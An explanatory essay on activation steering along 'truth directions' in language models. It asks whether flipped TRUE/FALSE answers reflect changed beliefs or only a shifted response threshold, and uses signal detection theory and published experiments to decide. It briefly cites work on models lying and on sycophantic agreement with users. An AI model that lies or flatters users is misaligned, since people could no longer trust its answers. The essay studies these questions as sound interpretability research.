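# Whether steering a truth direction changes what a language model believes or only how readily it says "true"

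## Truth directions, and what a flipped answer could mean

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations along which true and false statements differ. Researchers find one by giving the model statements they already know to be true or false and comparing the activations. Steering means shifting the activations along that direction while the model runs, and it often leads the model to call a false statement true after previously calling it false.

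Interest in truth directions comes largely from the problem of lying. Language models sometimes output statements that, by other signs, they have the information to reject. If a model has an internal record of what is true, people could compare that record with its answers, and perhaps correct them. A classifier can pick up a pattern in the activations that the model never uses, but if steering along a direction changes the answer, the direction has some effect on the model. It is harder to establish what that effect is. The model may answer "true" because it now treats the statement as true, or for reasons unrelated to the statement, such as a general readiness to agree.

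### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of processing steps called layers. In each layer, an operation called attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network updates each token's list separately. The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. Researchers specify which activations they mean by giving a layer and a token position, such as layer 15 at the full stop. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

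Information moves only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the model therefore chooses its next word from a single activation, the one above the last token at the last layer, so anything in the sentence that affects the answer has to reach that position. People look for a truth signal at the end of a sentence because activations at earlier tokens are computed without the whole claim.

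A probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that learns to read a property such as truth from the activations. A linear probe has the form

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h is the activation for a statement, μ is the average activation over the training statements, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the vector w until the probe sorts true statements from false ones. The trained w is the truth direction. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fit one such probe at every layer.

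There is an even simpler recipe. Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, favour this difference-in-means direction because a trained classifier can learn a direction that works less well for steering. Suppose truth runs along one direction and another feature, such as the topic of the sentence, runs along a second direction that partly overlaps with it. The classifier tilts its own direction to cancel the overlap. This helps it separate true statements from false ones, but its direction no longer matches the truth direction, so part of any push along it goes in other directions.

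Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is the direction and α sets the strength and sign of the push. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how early optimism about steering has faded because its effect varies a good deal with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer.

The usual score for a true-or-false answer is the margin, log P("TRUE") − log P("FALSE"), where P is the probability the model assigns to each word as the next one. If a model gives "TRUE" a probability of 0.6 and "FALSE" 0.3, the margin is log 2, or about 0.69. A margin of zero means the two words are equally likely. Steering flips an answer when it moves the margin across zero.

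### How Marks and Tegmark flipped the answer

Marks and Tegmark tested LLaMA-2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, on simple statements whose answers the models had very likely learned: which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, which of two numbers is larger. They first looked for where in the model the truth of a statement might be represented. Their prompt gave two worked examples, Tokyo in Japan with the label TRUE and Hanoi in Poland with the label FALSE, and ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". A second prompt replaced Chicago with Toronto, which made the last statement true. They ran the Toronto prompt and stored its activations. Then they ran the Chicago prompt many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and one token with its Toronto counterpart, and recorded the margin. Interpretability researchers call this patching.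 If a swap moves the margin a long way towards TRUE, the activation at that layer and token influences the answer.

In the 13-billion-parameter model, the influential spots fell into three groups. Group (a) probably holds the identity of the city, Chicago or Toronto. Group (c) holds the answer, since applying the model's final decoding step directly to these activations gives words like "true" and "TRUE" as the top candidates. Group (b) lies between them, over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model has processed the whole claim but not yet the words "This statement is:". Marks and Tegmark proposed that group (b) stores whether the statement is true.

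That is a reasonable guess, but patching alone cannot confirm it. Patching in Toronto's activations at group (b) transfers everything they encode from the Toronto sentence, including the association between Toronto and Canada. Marks and Tegmark note that "close association" is a feature that could be mistaken for truth in this kind of data.

They used different statements for the steering experiment, so the Chicago prompt plays no part in the steering scores, a detail that summaries of the work often omit. They fitted a difference-in-means direction on city statements and their negations ("The city of ... is not in ..."), then tested it on claims about what Spanish words mean in English, again after two worked examples. They scaled the vector so that adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one, as measured by the probe. They added the vector to every group (b) activation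 when the test statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true.

The score is the normalized indirect effect, or NIE. It uses plain probabilities where the margin uses logarithms. Let PD be the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), with PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones, and an asterisk for runs with the edit. For false statements,

NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

and for true statements the same formula holds with the signs exchanged. Take invented numbers: if false statements average −0.6, true ones average +0.6, and the edit lifts the false ones to +0.42, the NIE is 1.02 / 1.2, or 0.85. A score of 0 means that the edit did nothing. A score of 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as firmly as it labels real truths.

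On LLaMA-2-13B the added vector scored 0.85 and the subtracted vector 0.97. The 70-billion-parameter model gave 0.81 and 0.95. Other directions, and other ways of fitting them, did very differently on the 13B model:

| Direction fitted on | Recipe | Added to false statements | Subtracted from true statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
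| City statements and their negations | Logistic regression (trained classifier) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| City statements only | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely last words in nonfactual text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

The logistic regression probe classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the difference in means did, but steering with it shifted the model's answer far less. So a direction that accurately separates true statements from false ones doesn't necessarily have much effect on the answer.

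The bottom row is a reason to doubt that the top row is evidence of belief. Marks and Tegmark built that direction from text that states no facts, by contrasting passages that end in the model's most probable word with passages that end in its hundredth most probable. The direction classifies truth worse than chance on some datasets, yet steering with it recovers 70 percent of the gap on false statements. Part of the explanation may be that truth and text probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (0.95, measured with the 70B model). Marks and Tegmark list the result among their unresolved questions.

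*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for experiments of this kind and reproduces the main steering result as a test case. The team computed the direction from layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, added or subtracted it at the two positions around the final full stop in layers 8 through 14, and obtained 0.88 and 0.98. Because they used the same model and test statements as the original experiment, the agreement shows that the measurement is stable but doesn't settle what it means. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) reports that steering along truth vectors also reliably flips the output of four newer models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and SmolLM families.

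However, the experiment only added the vector to false statements and only subtracted it from true ones. A vector that raises the margin by the same amount on every statement, regardless of content, could therefore still get perfect scores. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering this way, as a constant shift in log odds. Suppose the margin starts at −2 for false statements and +2 for true ones, and the vector shifts it by 4. Adding the vector moves the false statements to +2 and subtracting it moves the true ones to −2, so both NIE scores are a perfect 1.

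But adding the same vector to the true statements would move them to +6, so true and false statements would still be 4 apart. The model's sensitivity, which is how well its answers separate true from false, would be unchanged. Its criterion would be lower, meaning that it would need less evidence to answer "true". We can't tell from the published scores whether steering has only lowered the model's criterion or has changed what it believes about each sentence.

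### What could produce the flip

If the edit flips the model's answer on the Chicago sentence from FALSE to TRUE, several different changes inside the model could have caused this.

The most superficial possible reason for a flipped answer is a preference for one answer word. The edit feeds into the activations that determine the next token and makes "TRUE" more probable, whatever "TRUE" means in the prompt. This can look like a response to truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that pushing one model along a direction for a true-or-false bit made it more likely to answer truthfully when the bit was 1 and less likely when it was 0. Pushing the other way reversed the pattern. A simple bias towards one answer would produce these results.

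A tendency to affirm is broader than a preference for one word. If steering increases this tendency, the model becomes more likely to answer "true", "yes" or "I agree", and it would pick the affirmative option even if that option had another name. A model may also be biased before steering, and not necessarily toward agreement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for a bias toward agreeing in language models and found a bias toward answering "no".

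A model may agree that Chicago is in Canada because someone has just said so, a habit researchers call sycophancy. There is some evidence that directions fitted on bare facts are not sycophancy directions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and tested them on cases in which a chat model had dropped its own answer to match a user's. The probes scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A pure agreement direction should have done better. But steering along a direction can cause sycophancy even if the direction doesn't detect it. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction overlapped almost equally with the activations for sycophantic agreement and those for agreement with facts, so steering one kind of agreement is likely to change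 the other.

Greater confidence is a less natural explanation for a flipped answer, because by itself it should not reverse a firm one. Suppose the margin between TRUE and FALSE is the evidence times a gain, plus a fixed offset. Raising the gain makes a strong FALSE stronger. It flips FALSE to TRUE only where the evidence already pointed weakly to TRUE and the offset kept the answer at FALSE. This is more plausible for a half-remembered fact than for the claim that Chicago is in Canada.

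However, much of what some truth directions control does seem to be confidence. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured how far the model preferred the correct answer to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5 percent. The effect was close to zero where the model initially favoured the wrong answer and about 0.10 where it was already surest of the right one. A single direction fitted across all the domains lowered the difference by 0.07. Ying and colleagues describe their interventions as changing confidence but not reliably flipping answers. This seems at odds with the large scores from 2023, but the two experiments differ in the model, the direction, the place of the edit and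 the kind of answer, since the 2023 experiment asked for a true-or-false label and this one asked for a fact.

The last two candidates on this list concern the claim itself. In one, the edit changes the model's truth verdict, its internal marking of this one sentence as true or false, and the model bases its answer on that verdict. In the other, the edit changes the model's belief about where Chicago is. The two are easy to confuse because a person who marks a sentence true usually believes it, but a language model's verdict could change without its belief changing. The edit is applied to the last word and full stop of one sentence, while the model learned the association between Chicago and the United States in training and can recall it from its parameters whenever the name comes up.

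Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, studied pairs such as a picture of children playing in water and the claim that the children are wet. A model could accept the premise because it has been asserted, or rely on its own degree of belief in it. To test whether truth directions play a role in this, they moved the premise's activation along the direction and measured where the later claim landed on it. Their results suggest that a premise affects a conclusion partly through this direction. Editing a false sentence's position along the direction might well change how the model judges the next sentence in the same prompt, even if its stored facts stay the same. However, the probes' outputs also shifted when the preceding sentence was irrelevant.

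### Taking the surrounding text to be reliable

Another possibility is that the edit leads the model to treat the whole text as generally accurate, so it labels the Chicago sentence TRUE as it would any other sentence there.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) reach a similar idea in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, where they ask why a model trained only to predict words would encode truth at all. They propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects an error early in a page can predict the rest better. They tested for this clustering in news articles whose reported events annotators had rated for certainty. Of the events rated certainly true or certainly false, 2.09 percent were certainly false. If falsehoods fell at random, two events from the same article would both be false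 with probability 0.00044. The observed rate was 0.0009, about double. The clustering is clear, but the evidence is a little indirect, because an event that did not happen is only a rough proxy for a writer's error.

They then built a small world in which the advantage has an exact size. Each training example is a string of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject, another attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the string is truthful has to spread its bet on the last token, giving the correct attribute a probability of only about ρ. A model that knows which kind of string it is reading can be certain in the truthful ones. When the set of attributes is very large, the saving in prediction error per string is

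H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the strings are truthful and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. The incentive gets smaller as falsehoods become rarer, but it doesn't disappear.

Their one-layer model learns to recall the correct attribute when it reads the subject, then subtract the attribute actually present when it reads that. If the two match, they largely cancel and leave a shorter vector than if they differ. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length, which magnifies what remains after a match. As a result, its prediction for the second attribute is sharp after a true pair and flat after a false one. When all the model's parameters were free to train, it learned the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a clean line between true and false strings appeared only after about 7,500.

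In this model, a probe would therefore label as "truth" a signal about earlier text that sets how confident the model is in its next recall. This signal combines two of the explanations for a flip, reliability and confidence.

A real model, Llama-3-8B, behaves in a way that fits this account. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it sentences about which languages people speak and had it complete the last one. Putting two false sentences in front, rather than two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of 4.55. They then took the difference between the average true and average false activations at layer 11 and added it at three times its natural size. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise again, even after false sentences. They call theirs one mechanism among possible others, and Llama matches it only in behaviour. Still, the result makes reliability a serious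 candidate for what the direction tracks. If the direction does track reliability, the same vector that gets a false sentence labelled TRUE may also make the model better at recalling facts straight afterwards.

### Four standards for belief, and a working definition

Whether any of this could amount to a belief depends on how "belief" is defined. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation in a language model, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

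Accuracy requires that the verdicts a probe reads from the representation be mostly right on matters where we would expect the model to know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why a system succeeds, and mostly false ones would not. But many properties, such as being easy to look up or being what most people think, coincide with truth on any usable set of test statements, so a probe can be accurate without tracking truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Herrmann and Levinstein found a cruder case in earlier work. When they added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of another team's probes dropped from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, depending on the layer and the training method. The probes still failed to generalise after some training on other negated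 sentences.

Coherence requires a method's verdicts to be consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict, and a method that works on two sentences should also work when "and" joins them. Coherence alone is weak evidence that a method tracks truth, because a method that tracked what most Westerners believe would be about as coherent.

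Uniformity requires the same representation to work across subjects, from cities to numbers to plants. Herrmann and Levinstein saw weak evidence against it in 2024, and results since then are mixed. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on plain city statements in Llama-3.1-8B. It was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it got the negated versions almost exactly backwards, because at that depth it was mainly tracking whether the sentence was affirmative. The problem cleared up in the middle layers, but arithmetic statements became readable only in later layers. Ying and colleagues found that probes carried over well among their five kinds of truth, and that training on all the domains together produced a direction that worked for every one. This was the same sort of general direction that failed to steer the model, so uniformity looks more attainable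 for reading a model than for changing it.

Steering is meant to test the standard of use, which requires the model to rely on the representation the way an agent relies on a belief when deciding what to do. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model reads that it is raining, that it does not want to get wet, and that it can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If someone pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, then it was using the representation as a belief.

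They also cite Marks and Tegmark's intervention as the sort of evidence that bears on use, while noting that no comprehensive test exists. That intervention is quite different from the umbrella case. The umbrella question never mentions truth, and the edited fact affects the answer only through practical reasoning. In Marks and Tegmark's test, the model gives a TRUE-or-FALSE label a few tokens after the edit, and it needs only the mark itself to do so.

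For the purpose of judging steering, a belief is a state about a particular matter that the model uses consistently across the questions and inferences that depend on that matter. A model that believes Chicago is in Canada should show it when asked what currency to bring, or whether the drive from Detroit crosses a border. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, similarly counts a model as holding a belief when its answers stay consistent over several related questions, and finds that larger models pass such checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether a model's different outputs could be predicted from one underlying state, and grants that a sceptic could accept every such prediction and still refuse to call the state a belief. We can leave that dispute open here, because the definition describes something an experimenter can look for.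 A model's verdict on whether a single sentence is true is not enough to show a belief in this sense.

### What each explanation predicts

Nearly all the explanations predict the same answer to the plain question of whether the statement is true, so telling them apart requires other questions. The predictions in the table at the end of this section assume that the experimenter adds the vector only at the last word and full stop of "The city of Chicago is in Canada." and edits nothing after that. Adding the vector to each later statement as well is a different test. In that test, the changed-verdict explanation predicts TRUE for every sentence that carries the vector, which is also what a tendency to affirm predicts.

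With a reversed answer code, the prompt tells the model to write FALSE for a correct statement and TRUE for an incorrect one, so a bias toward the word "TRUE" and a change in the model's judgment would have opposite effects on its answer. The correct answer to "Is it false that Chicago is in Canada?" is yes, so a model that merely affirms more readily should get it right. The negated statement "The city of Chicago is not in Canada. This statement is:" distinguishes a model that now believes Chicago is in Canada, which should answer FALSE, from one that calls every statement true.

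The question "Which country is Chicago in?" avoids the answer words and is the most direct test of belief in the set. However, a model that sides with the speaker could also answer "Canada". The reliability explanation doesn't clearly predict the answer. A model that trusts the text might accept what the text has just asserted, or, if Ravfogel and colleagues are right about what the signal does, it might recall the correct country more confidently.

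Testing unrelated statements can show whether steering affects more than the model's answers about Chicago. Researchers have already run this kind of control on other steering vectors. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), injecting vectors for particular concepts into Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions that it normally answers no. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the check on a Qwen model and a Llama model, with 20 questions and 750 steered trials per question. It found no general increase in yes answers, with isolated exceptions such as Llama saying yes in 11.2 percent of trials when asked whether snakes have eyelids. A truth direction is much more likely than these ordinary concept vectors to affect yes-or-no answers in general, so each new one needs its own check.

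Each row describes an explanation in its pure form. A real vector may well mix several.

| Explanation | Plain question | Reversed answer code | "Is it false that Chicago is in Canada?" | Negated statement | "Which country is Chicago in?" | Unrelated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | FALSE | TRUE | Yes | TRUE | United States | Usual answers |
| Preference for the word "TRUE" | TRUE | TRUE, more firmly | Yes, unchanged | TRUE, more firmly | United States | More TRUE, if the lean lasts to the next answer |
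| Tendency to affirm | TRUE | FALSE, the word that now means "true" | Yes, more firmly | TRUE, more firmly | United States | More TRUE, for true and false statements alike |
| Agreement with the speaker | TRUE | FALSE | No, to match the speaker | TRUE, if the same speaker asserts it | Canada, to match the speaker | More TRUE for whatever the speaker asserts |
| Greater confidence | FALSE, more firmly; TRUE only if the model already leaned that way | TRUE, more firmly | Yes, more firmly | TRUE, more firmly | United States, more firmly | Usual answers, more firmly |
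| Changed truth verdict on this sentence | TRUE | FALSE | No, if the model consults the marked sentence | TRUE, unless the model infers otherwise from the marked sentence | United States | No change |
| Changed belief about where Chicago is | TRUE | FALSE | No | FALSE | Canada | No change, except where the answer depends on Chicago's country |
| Surrounding text taken as reliable | TRUE | FALSE | No | Unclear, since the text now contradicts itself | Canada if the model accepts the sentence; United States, more firmly, if it only expects true answers to follow | More TRUE within the same text; no change in a separate one |

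## Scoring true and false statements together

Several explanations in the table above predict that steering will make a model answer TRUE more often for both true and false statements. An experimenter can test this by adding the same vector, with the same sign and strength, for every statement in a mixed set and scoring the true and false ones together.

### Why one vector tends to move a threshold

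A short calculation shows why both groups should move toward TRUE by about the same amount. Let m(h) be the margin that the model ends with when the activation at the edited position is h. For a small edit,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α (g · v)

Here g is the gradient of the margin, which gives how fast the margin changes with each number in h, and g · v is how fast the margin changes along the steering vector v. If g · v is 0.5, steering with strength 4 raises the margin by 2.

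The experimenter uses the same v and α for every statement, so the statement can affect the size of the shift only through g. If g · v is the same for "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Toronto is in Canada", both margins rise by the same amount. The gap between them, which is the sign that the model knows the two cities are in different countries, doesn't change. The experimenter built the vector before choosing either sentence, so any effect specific to Chicago must come from how the rest of the model responds to the vector in that sentence.

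In most truth experiments, g · v probably doesn't vary much, because the prompts share a template and a pair of answer words, and the edit is made at the same place in each. But a language model is not linear. Attention copies different information depending on the content, and the model rescales activations to a standard length between steps, so the effect of adding the same vector depends on the activation it is added to. Rescaling matters most at high strengths. When αv is much longer than h, the sum h + αv points in almost the same direction for every statement, and the rescaled activations become nearly identical. The model then loses most of the information about the individual statement at that position.

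Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues give the constant shift a Bayesian form in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model's behaviour as a bet between a concept and its opposite, and write the log odds of the concept as

log odds = aα + b + γN^κ

where α is the steering strength, b is the log odds before any steering or examples, N is the number of worked examples in the prompt, and a, γ and κ are constants that they fit to the data. Since κ is below 1, each further example counts for less than the one before. Examples act as evidence. Steering changes the prior odds, which are the odds the model starts from before it looks at the input.

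For a truth direction, the concept would be "this statement is true", and steering would resemble telling a quiz contestant that nine out of ten statements in the quiz are true. This raises the contestant's log odds of "true" by log 9, about 2.2, on every question. An answer that leaned weakly toward "false", at −1, flips to "true", while a confident "false", at −5, stays "false". In both cases, the contestant has learned how often the quiz's statements are true, but nothing about the facts they describe.

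The formula predicts behaviour well. The team tested for personas, such as a psychopathic or a narcissistic one, by asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements. The persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a general lean toward "Yes" could not be mistaken for the persona. At steering strengths that the team had left out of the fit, the predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98.

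This is weaker support for an equal shift on every input than it looks, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to average behaviour and say that it fits averages better than it fits the raw data. A shift of 2 on every statement could give much the same average as a shift of 4 on half of them and none on the rest. The log odds rose in a straight line only at moderate steering strengths, and much stronger steering took the activations outside the range where the formula applies. Steering had no clear effect in one model, phi-4-mini-instruct. None of the concepts tested was truth. A constant shift is still a sensible default assumption for truth directions, but it needs to be tested for each new vector.

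One such test plots each statement's margin after steering against its margin before. A constant shift gives a line with slope 1, raised by the size of the shift. If the vector overwrites the model's verdict with "true", the line is flat because every statement ends near the same margin. If the vector raises confidence, the slope is above 1.

The scatter of individual statements around the line also matters. Suppose the average true and false statements are 2.56 spreads apart, where a spread is the standard deviation of the margins within each group. If the shifts vary at random with a standard deviation of half a spread, the separation falls to 2.56 / √1.25, or about 2.29. This modest loss shows only that the vector adds noise. Systematic variation is stronger evidence against a pure threshold. A single threshold couldn't explain a vector that raised the margins of claims about cities by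 4 and left those of claims about arithmetic unchanged. If the vector raised only the margins of claims that depend on where Chicago is, that would begin to look like a changed belief.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Many experiments record only the model's answers, without the margins. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people pick a faint signal out of noise, gives a way to score answers alone. It assumes that each statement produces some amount of evidence for "true" and that the model answers "true" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The experimenter measures two rates. The hit rate H is the share of true statements that the model calls true, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of false statements that it calls true. Then

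d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence for true statements and the average for false ones, in units of their spread. The criterion c is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. A model with a positive c leans toward answering "false", and one with a negative c leans toward "true".

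If an unsteered model calls 90 of 100 true statements and 10 of 100 false statements true, its hit rate H is 0.9 and its false-alarm rate FA is 0.1. Then d′ = 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 and c = 0. If steering moves only the threshold, c changes while d′ stays at 2.56, and the new rates follow from z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c.

| Criterion c | d′ | True statements the model calls true | False statements the model calls true | Accuracy |
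|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 2.56 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| −0.9 | 2.56 | 98.5% | 35% | 82% |
| −3 | 2.56 | nearly 100% | 96% | 52% |
| +3 | 2.56 | 4% | nearly 0% | 52% |

At c = −3 the model calls almost everything true. Of the 90 false statements it originally labelled correctly, about 86 switch to "true". At c = +3 the same number of true statements switch to "false". So an experimenter who adds the vector to false statements and subtracts it from true ones could report that about 95 percent of correct labels switched in each direction, even though d′ stayed at 2.56 throughout.

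A test that steers only false statements toward "true" measures FA but not H. Suppose FA rises from 10 to 96 percent. If the same push would raise H from 90 to nearly 100 percent, discrimination is intact and c has fallen by 3. If H would stay at 90 percent, d′ has fallen to slightly below zero, so the model now accepts false statements slightly more often than true ones. The one-sided test gives the same score in both cases. Both halves of the Marks and Tegmark experiment have this problem.

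d′ and c don't show where in the model the change happened. Raising the internal evidence for every statement by one unit produces exactly the same answers as lowering the threshold for saying "true" by one unit. A uniform increase in how true the model judges statements to be would therefore also appear as a fall in c. An unchanged d′ counts against steering having changed the model's beliefs about particular facts, because a model that had come to place Chicago in Canada and Paris in Japan would be worse at telling true statements about cities from false ones.

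### What near-total label switching leaves open

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma report that truth vectors reliably flip the output of four newer models. They measured this with a switching score, the share of outputs that changed from True to False or from False to True. For each of eight datasets, they computed a difference-in-means direction on 80 percent of the statements and steered the models on the remaining 20 percent, with and without a supporting passage in the prompt. SmolLM3 switched every time and Mistral-Nemo at least 98 percent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B switched every time except in one condition, where it switched 71 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B ranged from 11 to 100 percent.

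The score combines the two steering directions and gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for a single push applied to both true and false statements. A fixed d′ of 2.56 and a large enough change in c would produce nearly the same figures. The published figures also come from the layer and strength that gave the most switching. If steering shifts the margin by a constant amount, switching increases with strength until the model breaks down, so this selection favours the largest push over the most informative one.

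Qwen's lower figures are consistent with this. In 14 of its 16 conditions the best strength was 50, the highest value in the published list, whereas Llama's best strength was never above 15. Qwen's margins may have started further from zero than the search could push them. This does not show that steering moved only a threshold in these models. Settling that question would take another run with the signs exchanged, pushing true statements up and false ones down.

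### Steering that moves the criterion

We have to look outside work on truth directions for an experiment that scored both numbers under steering. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied the related problem of how language models decide whether an action is warranted. A model can fail at this because it can't recognise when to act, or because it recognises when to act but is too reluctant to do so. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

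To separate them, they built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about everyday tools. A typical question describes a very dry room and asks whether using a humidifier is a wise choice, Yes or No. The state of the room is a whole number v, with 0 as normal, and the tool moves it by t. The evidence for acting is how much closer the tool brings the room to normal:

ΔU = |v| − |v + t|

A very dry room has v = −2, and a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings it to 0, so ΔU = 2 and the right answer is Yes. In a dangerously wet room, where v = 3, the same humidifier raises v to 5, so ΔU = 3 − 5 = −2 and the right answer is No. Both questions require the same knowledge about humidifiers, so a model has to take the state of the room into account to get both right.

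Dong and colleagues then fitted each model's rate of Yes answers with an S-shaped curve,

P(Yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ))

The slope a corresponds to d′, the sensitivity, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses one half, corresponds to c, the criterion. The fits cover 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family, as a capability should. In the Qwen3 family it went from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. The criterion showed no such trend, and two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had values of +2.18 and −1.10. The exact values of τ need some care, because in 9 of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion the Yes rate never reached one half, so the crossing point is extrapolated from the fitted curve.

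For the steering experiment they trained a probe to predict the model's own Yes or No answers to the FLIPACT questions, ignoring which answers were correct, and added the resulting direction to the activations of five models. They tested the effect on 600 examples from When2Call, a separate benchmark in which the model chooses between calling a software tool and replying in some other way. The criterion moved toward acting in every model:

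| Model | c before | c after | Share of examples where the model calls the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | +0.39 | −0.13 | 37% → 55% |
| gemma-2-9b | +0.78 | +0.59 | 24% → 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.18 | −0.32 | 56% → 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.10 | +0.01 | 47% → 50% |
| phi-4 | −0.30 | −0.33 | 57% → 59% |

The Mistral shift was large, at least three times the shift from random directions of the same length. It stayed the same size when the team chose the steering strength on half of the examples and measured the shift on the other half. The phi-4 shift disappeared in the same test. Eleven of the sixteen models moved significantly toward acting, but only four of them also had a shift at least three times that from random directions and kept at least half of it after the team removed any overlap with directions for refusal, sycophancy and general engagement.

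The evidence that sensitivity did not change is a little weaker in this experiment. The team chose the steering strength from those that kept d′ within 25 percent of its original value, so the results could not show a larger loss. Steering probably also made Mistral somewhat worse at telling true statements from false ones, because its accuracy fell by 3.2 points even though its criterion ended closer to zero, where accuracy should peak if d′ is fixed.

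Better evidence comes from a follow-up in which they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, so that the shift ended up in the weights. They tested the trained models on benchmarks they hadn't used to choose the steering strength, and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen example where the model should act has a higher margin than a randomly chosen one where it shouldn't. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and adding a constant to every margin doesn't change it. In all four models, the criterion moved toward acting on every benchmark they scored, while the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value on the five benchmarks where they could compute it.

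They also compared steering with a much cruder method, adding a constant to the model's score for one answer word. They chose the constant by the same rule as the steering strength, using fifty labelled examples. On the benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding the constant matched or beat steering in 19 of 20 pairings of model and benchmark. Anyone who claims that a truth vector does more than shift a threshold could test this by adding a constant to the log-probability of "TRUE" and checking whether the vector's results differ.

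Steering for truthfulness can also raise accuracy by correcting a bad threshold, without improving the model's knowledge. When models that imitated their steered copies started out too reluctant to act, their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on cases where the model should act and cases where it should not) rose by up to six points. When they started out too ready to act, it usually fell. Someone who saw only the first group might wrongly conclude that steering had improved the models' judgment about when to act.

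### A threshold on the evidence, or a preference for a word

A fall in c can still mean two things. The model may need less evidence before it judges an action wise, or it may simply like the word "Yes". Dong and colleagues separated these by asking the same questions in reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where No now means that the model would act. They then converted the answers back, so that every rate was a rate of acting. Suppose the model has a threshold on the evidence, τ_d, and a preference for the word "No", b. The preference makes the model look reluctant under the original wording and eager under the reversed one:

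τ(original) = τ_d + b

τ(reversed) = τ_d − b

Half the sum of the two gives the threshold, and half the difference gives the word preference. Three models show how much this matters. Under the original wording, two of them look almost equally reluctant:

| Model | τ, original wording | τ, reversed wordings | Threshold τ_d | Preference for "No", b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | +3.33 | +3.91 | +3.62 | −0.29 |
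| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |

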